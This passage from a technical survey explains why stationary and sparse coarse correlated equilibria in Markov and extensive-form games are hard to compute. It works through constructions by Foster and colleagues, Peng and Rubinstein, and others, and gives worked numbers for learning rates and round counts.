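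Backward induction finds this pattern if we cut the game off after some number of steps. Each decision then depends only on later decisions that are already fixed, so the dependence is never circular. Discounting keeps the error from the cutoff small. With γ = 1/2, everything after the seventh step is worth less than 1% of the most a player can earn. With γ = 0.99, the same accuracy takes 459 steps, so the policy is 459 times as large as a stationary one.

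In zero-sum games, running backward induction for long enough also produces a nearly stationary policy. The value of a zero-sum stage game never changes by more than its payoffs do, and discounting shrinks every change at each step back, so the values settle. But the value of a CCE can jump when payoffs change slightly, as in the button-pressing games of Xie and colleagues. In the two-state game, backward induction keeps cycling through the same four decisions however long it runs.

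### One player controls the transitions

The proof for turn-based games leaves open whether stationary CCEs are hard to compute only because correlation is useless in those games. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) answers this with two-player games in which both players act in every state and affect the rewards, but only one, the controller, affects the next state. In these games a CCE can correlate the players' actions and be far from any Nash equilibrium. Finding a stationary CCE is still PPAD-complete, with two actions per player and a constant discount factor.

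The construction gives each variable of a circuit its own state, where both players choose 0 or 1. The second player earns 1 for matching the controller's action. The controller earns 1 whenever the second player chooses 1, so its own choice affects its payoff only through the next state. The discount factor is 1/16, and payoffs are scaled so that a reward of 1 in every step is worth 1 in total. The value of a variable is the probability $p$ that the second player chooses 1 in its state.

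To build a NOT gate with input $u$ and output $v$, let the controller's action in state $v$ decide what comes next. Action 0 leads to state $u$, and action 1 leads to a final state that is worth exactly 1/2 to the controller. The gate works as follows:

1. The value of state $u$ to the controller lies between $\tfrac{15}{16}p_u$ and $\tfrac{15}{16}p_u + \tfrac{1}{16}$, since nearly all of it comes from the first reward there.
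2. If $p_u$ is at most 1/4, state $u$ is worth at most 0.30. The controller prefers the final state and must choose action 1 in state $v$ with probability at least 15/16.
3. The second player must then choose 1 in state $v$ more than 3/4 of the time. Otherwise the two would match at most 13/16 of the time, while committing to 1 would match at least 15/16 of the time, and the gain would outweigh any later loss.
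4. If $p_u$ is at least 3/4, state $u$ is worth at least 0.70, and the same reasoning makes both players choose 0 in state $v$.

An input near 0 therefore produces an output near 1, and an input near 1 produces an output near 0. An OR gate works in a similar way. Inputs between 1/4 and 3/4 count as undecided, so the construction also needs a gate that turns one such input into two outputs, at least one of which is clearly 0 or 1. This gate compares the input with two thresholds, one between 1/4 and 1/3 and the other between 2/3 and 3/4, and no input is close to both.

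Only each player's own action probabilities carry the circuit's signals, so correlation between the players' actions does not break the circuit. Finding a perfect CCE to within a constant error is again hard without further assumptions, but the hardness result for the version that averages over starting states again depends on the PCP for PPAD conjecture.

The problem becomes easy if the controller's actions affect only the transitions and the other players alone determine the rewards. The others can compute a CCE for each state separately, and the controller then faces an ordinary single-agent problem.

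It also becomes easy if the players share a random seed when play begins. In a single-controller game, the controller's policy alone determines how often play visits each state. The controller's payoff is linear in those frequencies, and with the frequencies fixed, every other player's payoff is linear in that player's own policy. Every player can therefore run an efficient no-regret rule over stationary policies. The average play is a CCE in which the seed selects one profile of stationary policies, which the players follow from then on. The seed correlates their actions across states, which a single stationary joint policy cannot do.

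### One draw for the whole episode

This approach fails when every player can affect the transitions. In principle, players could still run MWU with complete policies as actions. With 10 steps, 100 states and 10 actions, there are $10^{1000}$ deterministic Markov policies, and the regret bound guarantees an average regret below 1, or 10% of the maximum payoff, after only about 115,000 rounds. But each player would have to maintain $10^{1000}$ weights.

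Some learning problems have shortcuts that simulate such a rule without storing the weights. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, showed that no shortcut works here unless PPAD problems have polynomial-time algorithms. If all players independently run an efficient rule for $T$ episodes and keep their regret low against any policy that may depend on the history of the episode, their average play is a sparse CCE, meaning a CCE that mixes only $T$ product policies. The paper proves that computing a sparse CCE is PPAD-hard even when one program knows the whole game and controls every player.

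Their proof starts from a two-player normal-form game whose Nash equilibria are hard to find. The players repeat it $H$ times per episode, where $H$ is the number of actions, and the state records the actions they have just played. Given a CCE that mixes $T$ product policies, the mediator secretly draws one of them at the start of each episode, and the players follow it to the end unless they opt out. A player who opts out can watch the opponent's actions and work out which policy the mediator drew, as in Shapley's game when the mediator repeated one cell. Over ten rounds, opting out there earns the row player 9⅓, compared with 5 for following the mediator.

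The policies in the mixture may themselves randomise, and two of them may be nearly identical, so the player can't always identify the right one. It is enough to forecast the opponent's next action. The player gives each of the $T$ policies a weight equal to the probability with which it would have produced the opponent's actions so far, and averages their predictions with these weights. This is MWU with the logarithm of that probability as the payoff. By a standard result, the forecasts differ from the opponent's true mixed strategy by at most

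$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{2H}}$$

on average over the $H$ rounds, measured by the largest difference in the probability of any event. With a million policies and 1,000 repetitions, this is about 0.083.

A player with good forecasts can play nearly a best reply in almost every round. If none of the mixed strategies in the $T$ policies were close to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, at least one player would gain a lot by playing this way, and the mixture would not be a CCE. So at least one policy must contain an approximate Nash equilibrium, which a program can find by testing every policy at every state and step. An efficient method for computing sparse CCEs would therefore solve the original game, which is hard. The argument works when $\ln T$ is small compared with $\varepsilon^2 H$, so it covers mixtures whose size is exponential in a power of the size of the game.

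This argument does not apply to backward induction with MWU, because the players draw a new round at every step. The resulting policy is still a mixture of product policies, but a far larger one. With 11,513 MWU rounds per stage game and ten steps, it mixes $11{,}513^{10}$ product policies, or about $4 \times 10^{40}$, which the players never have to list.

V-learning avoids this hardness result in the same way. According to Foster and colleagues, its output after $K$ episodes is a mixture of up to $K^{KHS+1}$ product policies. The V-learning papers had left open whether the policies that players use while learning keep everyone's regret low. Foster and colleagues show that these policies can't, unless PPAD problems are easy, because policies with low regret for everyone would form a sparse CCE.

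Players who share a random seed can easily achieve low regret. They can run V-learning for the first $T^{2/3}$ of $T$ episodes and follow its output for the rest, which keeps total regret at about $T^{2/3}$. With a million episodes, they would learn for 10,000 and then play the resulting CCE for the remaining 990,000. The hardness therefore applies to players who have no common signal.

The two-player proof assumes that each of the $T$ policies is Markov. If the policies can react to the history of play, the players can agree to punish anyone who deviates, and such threats can support equilibria unrelated to the hard game. Foster and colleagues block the threats with a third player, the kibitzer, an idea from earlier work on repeated games. In each round the kibitzer names one of the two players and an alternative action for them. The kibitzer earns what that player would have gained by switching,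 and the player loses the same amount. Some alternative is always at least as good on average as the strategy a player is using, so the others can't punish the kibitzer by holding its payoff below zero. It is open whether two players with history-dependent policies can find a sparse CCE efficiently.

When $m$ players don't know the game, any method that produces a sparse CCE needs a number of samples exponential in $m$, however much computing power it has. This lower bound therefore requires no complexity assumption. V-learning avoids an exponential number of samples because its output isn't sparse.

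One way to avoid this hardness is to weaken the definition of regret. Foster and colleagues point to a 2022 algorithm by Liad Erez and colleagues that keeps each player's regret at about $T^{3/4}$ compared with the best fixed Markov policy, which ignores earlier steps. But even the best Markov policy can earn less than a policy that remembers them. Suppose an opponent chooses 1 or 2 at random in the first step and repeats the choice in the second. A player earns 1/2 in the first step if the opponent chooses 1, and 1/2 in the second step for matching the opponent. Every Markov policy averages 1/2, while a player who remembers the first step can average 3/4.

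### How well independent learners can still do

Players can still learn independently without a shared signal, but at a very slow rate. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, by Asrın Efe Yorulmaz, Uğur Aydın and Tamer Başar, gives a rule that reaches a CCE with an error of order $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$ after $T$ episodes, even when deviations can depend on history.

Each player runs a smoothed form of optimistic MWU at every state, with a different learning rate for each step of the episode. In a normal-form game, every round counts equally in a player's regret, but in a Markov game, a late decision counts in proportion to how often the deviating policy would reach it. This frequency changes whenever the players change their earlier decisions, and they can't observe it. The learning rates keep it nearly constant by making early decisions change slowly and late ones quickly.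 With two steps, the learning rates are proportional to $T^{-4/7}$ for the first and $T^{-1/7}$ for the second.

The price of this is steep. The next table gives the number of episodes for ε = 0.01, leaving out the constants.

| Steps | Error after $T$ episodes | Episodes for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $T^{-3/4}$ | 464 |
| 2 | $T^{-3/7}$ | 46,000 |
| 5 | $T^{-3/16}$ | 46 billion |
| 10 | $T^{-3/31}$ | $4.6 \times 10^{20}$ |

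Every extra step multiplies the number of episodes by $1/\varepsilon$. The constants are raised to the same power, which makes the actual guarantee much weaker. For two players with ten actions each and two steps, the theorem requires about 150 billion episodes. Backward induction with MWU needs a shared signal, but with ten actions each and ten steps it takes 115 million rounds per stage game.

With discounting, players can ignore all but the first $O(\log(1/\varepsilon))$ steps, so the number of episodes is quasi-polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, even in a game that never ends. These counts assume that players learn the expected payoff of every action after each episode. If they see only their own states, actions and rewards, they must also estimate those payoffs. In that case, the theorem assumes that players who explore a little will reach every state reasonably often.

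Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar also prove that, under ETH for PPAD, for every fixed discount factor, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a sparse CCE whose error is inversely proportional to some power of the game's size. The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 refute the strict form of that assumption, but the proof needs only Rubinstein's bound for two-player Nash equilibria, which the weaker form also implies.

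### When players see the whole plan in advance

Under all the policies so far, players receive recommendations one state at a time. A mediator might instead give each player a complete policy before play begins. Anagnostides and colleagues use the example of a traffic coordinator that sends full routes to autonomous vehicles, which can inspect them before setting off.

Backward induction can then fail. In their example, player 1 chooses between a sure payoff of 5/4 and a second stage worth 3/2 on average. There, the players earn something only if both choose the same one of two actions. One action pays 2 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, the other pays 1 and 2, and a coin toss decides which one the mediator recommends. If player 1 has read the plan and enters only when the recommended action pays them 2, they get 13/8 on average, which is 1/8 more than they get by always entering.

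The plan fails as a correlated equilibrium (CE) but is still a CCE. If player 1 commits in advance to entering and always choosing the same action, the payoff is only 1 or 1/2, and the sure payoff is also below 3/2. The plan also remains a CE if the mediator reveals the second recommendation only after player 1 has entered.

Anagnostides and colleagues repair backward induction by using a stricter equilibrium for each stage game, the constant-expectation CE, in which a player's expected payoff is the same whichever recommendation they receive. The coin toss doesn't meet this condition because one recommendation is worth 2 to player 1 and the other is worth 1. The six-cell distribution in Shapley's game does, since every recommendation gives its recipient an expected payoff of 1/2. Every Nash equilibrium also meets the condition, so a constant-expectation CE always exists.

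The payoff condition isn't linear, because it compares averages that depend on the unknown probabilities. It becomes linear once each player's constant payoff is fixed. The algorithm goes through combinations of payoffs on a fine grid, solving a linear program for each, until one has a solution. It then uses those grid payoffs in the earlier stage games and continues backwards. The mediator draws the recommendations for different states independently, so even a player who has read the entire plan learns nothing that changes the value of any later state.

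With $n$ players, the running time is

$$S\left(\frac{AH}{\varepsilon}\right)^{O(n)}$$

apart from a factor for the number of digits in the payoffs. For two players, ten steps, payoffs between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the grid has 101 values per player, so each state takes at most 10,201 linear programs. With ten players, the number of combinations rises to about $10^{20}$.

Some growth of this kind is probably unavoidable if the recommendations for different states are independent. The problem is then PPAD-hard, even with two steps and two actions per player, when there are many players and the error is inversely proportional to their number. It is also PPAD-hard with three players and a constant number of states if the error must be exponentially small. It is not known whether linking the recommendations for different states could avoid this.

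### Games with hidden information

In the Markov games above, everyone sees the current state. Card games and auctions hide information, and computer scientists usually describe them as extensive-form games, which are trees of moves. A player can't tell apart the positions in one information set, such as all the deals consistent with the player's own cards.

Players can still learn an approximate CCE of such a game efficiently. For a fixed error, the known methods take a number of rounds roughly proportional to the number of information sets. In a normal-form game, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions, so one might hope for something similar here. Peng and Rubinstein showed that this is impossible for polynomial-time learners in games with three players, unless PPAD problems have quasi-polynomial algorithms. For some fixed error, the number of rounds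 must be at least

$$2^{\log_2^{1-o(1)} N}$$

for $N$ information sets, which is almost a power of $N$.

Peng and Rubinstein again repeat a hard game many times, so that players can discover which part of a sparse mixture they are in, and add a kibitzer. An earlier bound by Anagnostides, Kalavasis, Sandholm and Zampetakis had only the square root of the logarithm in the exponent and relied on ETH for PPAD. Its proof started from a normal-form game, whose approximate Nash equilibria an algorithm can find in quasi-polynomial time. Peng and Rubinstein start from a Bayesian game, in which each player has a private type, such as a hand of cards or a valuation in an auction. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium there is PPAD-complete even for a constant error, provided that the limit on gains from deviating applies to every type. A player might have a profitable deviation for only one rare type,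 so the kibitzer names a type as well as a player and an action.

Bayesian games don't need so many rounds. With $K$ types and $A$ actions, a player has $A^K$ strategies, and the standard bound for MWU over all of them is $K \ln A/(2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds. Peng and Rubinstein run a separate copy of MWU for each type, which removes the factor $K$. With 100 types, ten actions and ε = 0.01, the bound for a CCE falls from 1.15 million rounds to 11,513. They use the same idea to reach an approximate CE in a number of rounds that doesn't depend on the number of types but grows very quickly as ε shrinks.

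Running a separate copy of the algorithm for each type works because chance alone determines how often each type occurs, so low regret for every type adds up to low regret overall. In an extensive-form game, a player's earlier moves also affect how often each information set comes up, so these frequencies shift during learning, as they do for independent learners in a Markov game.
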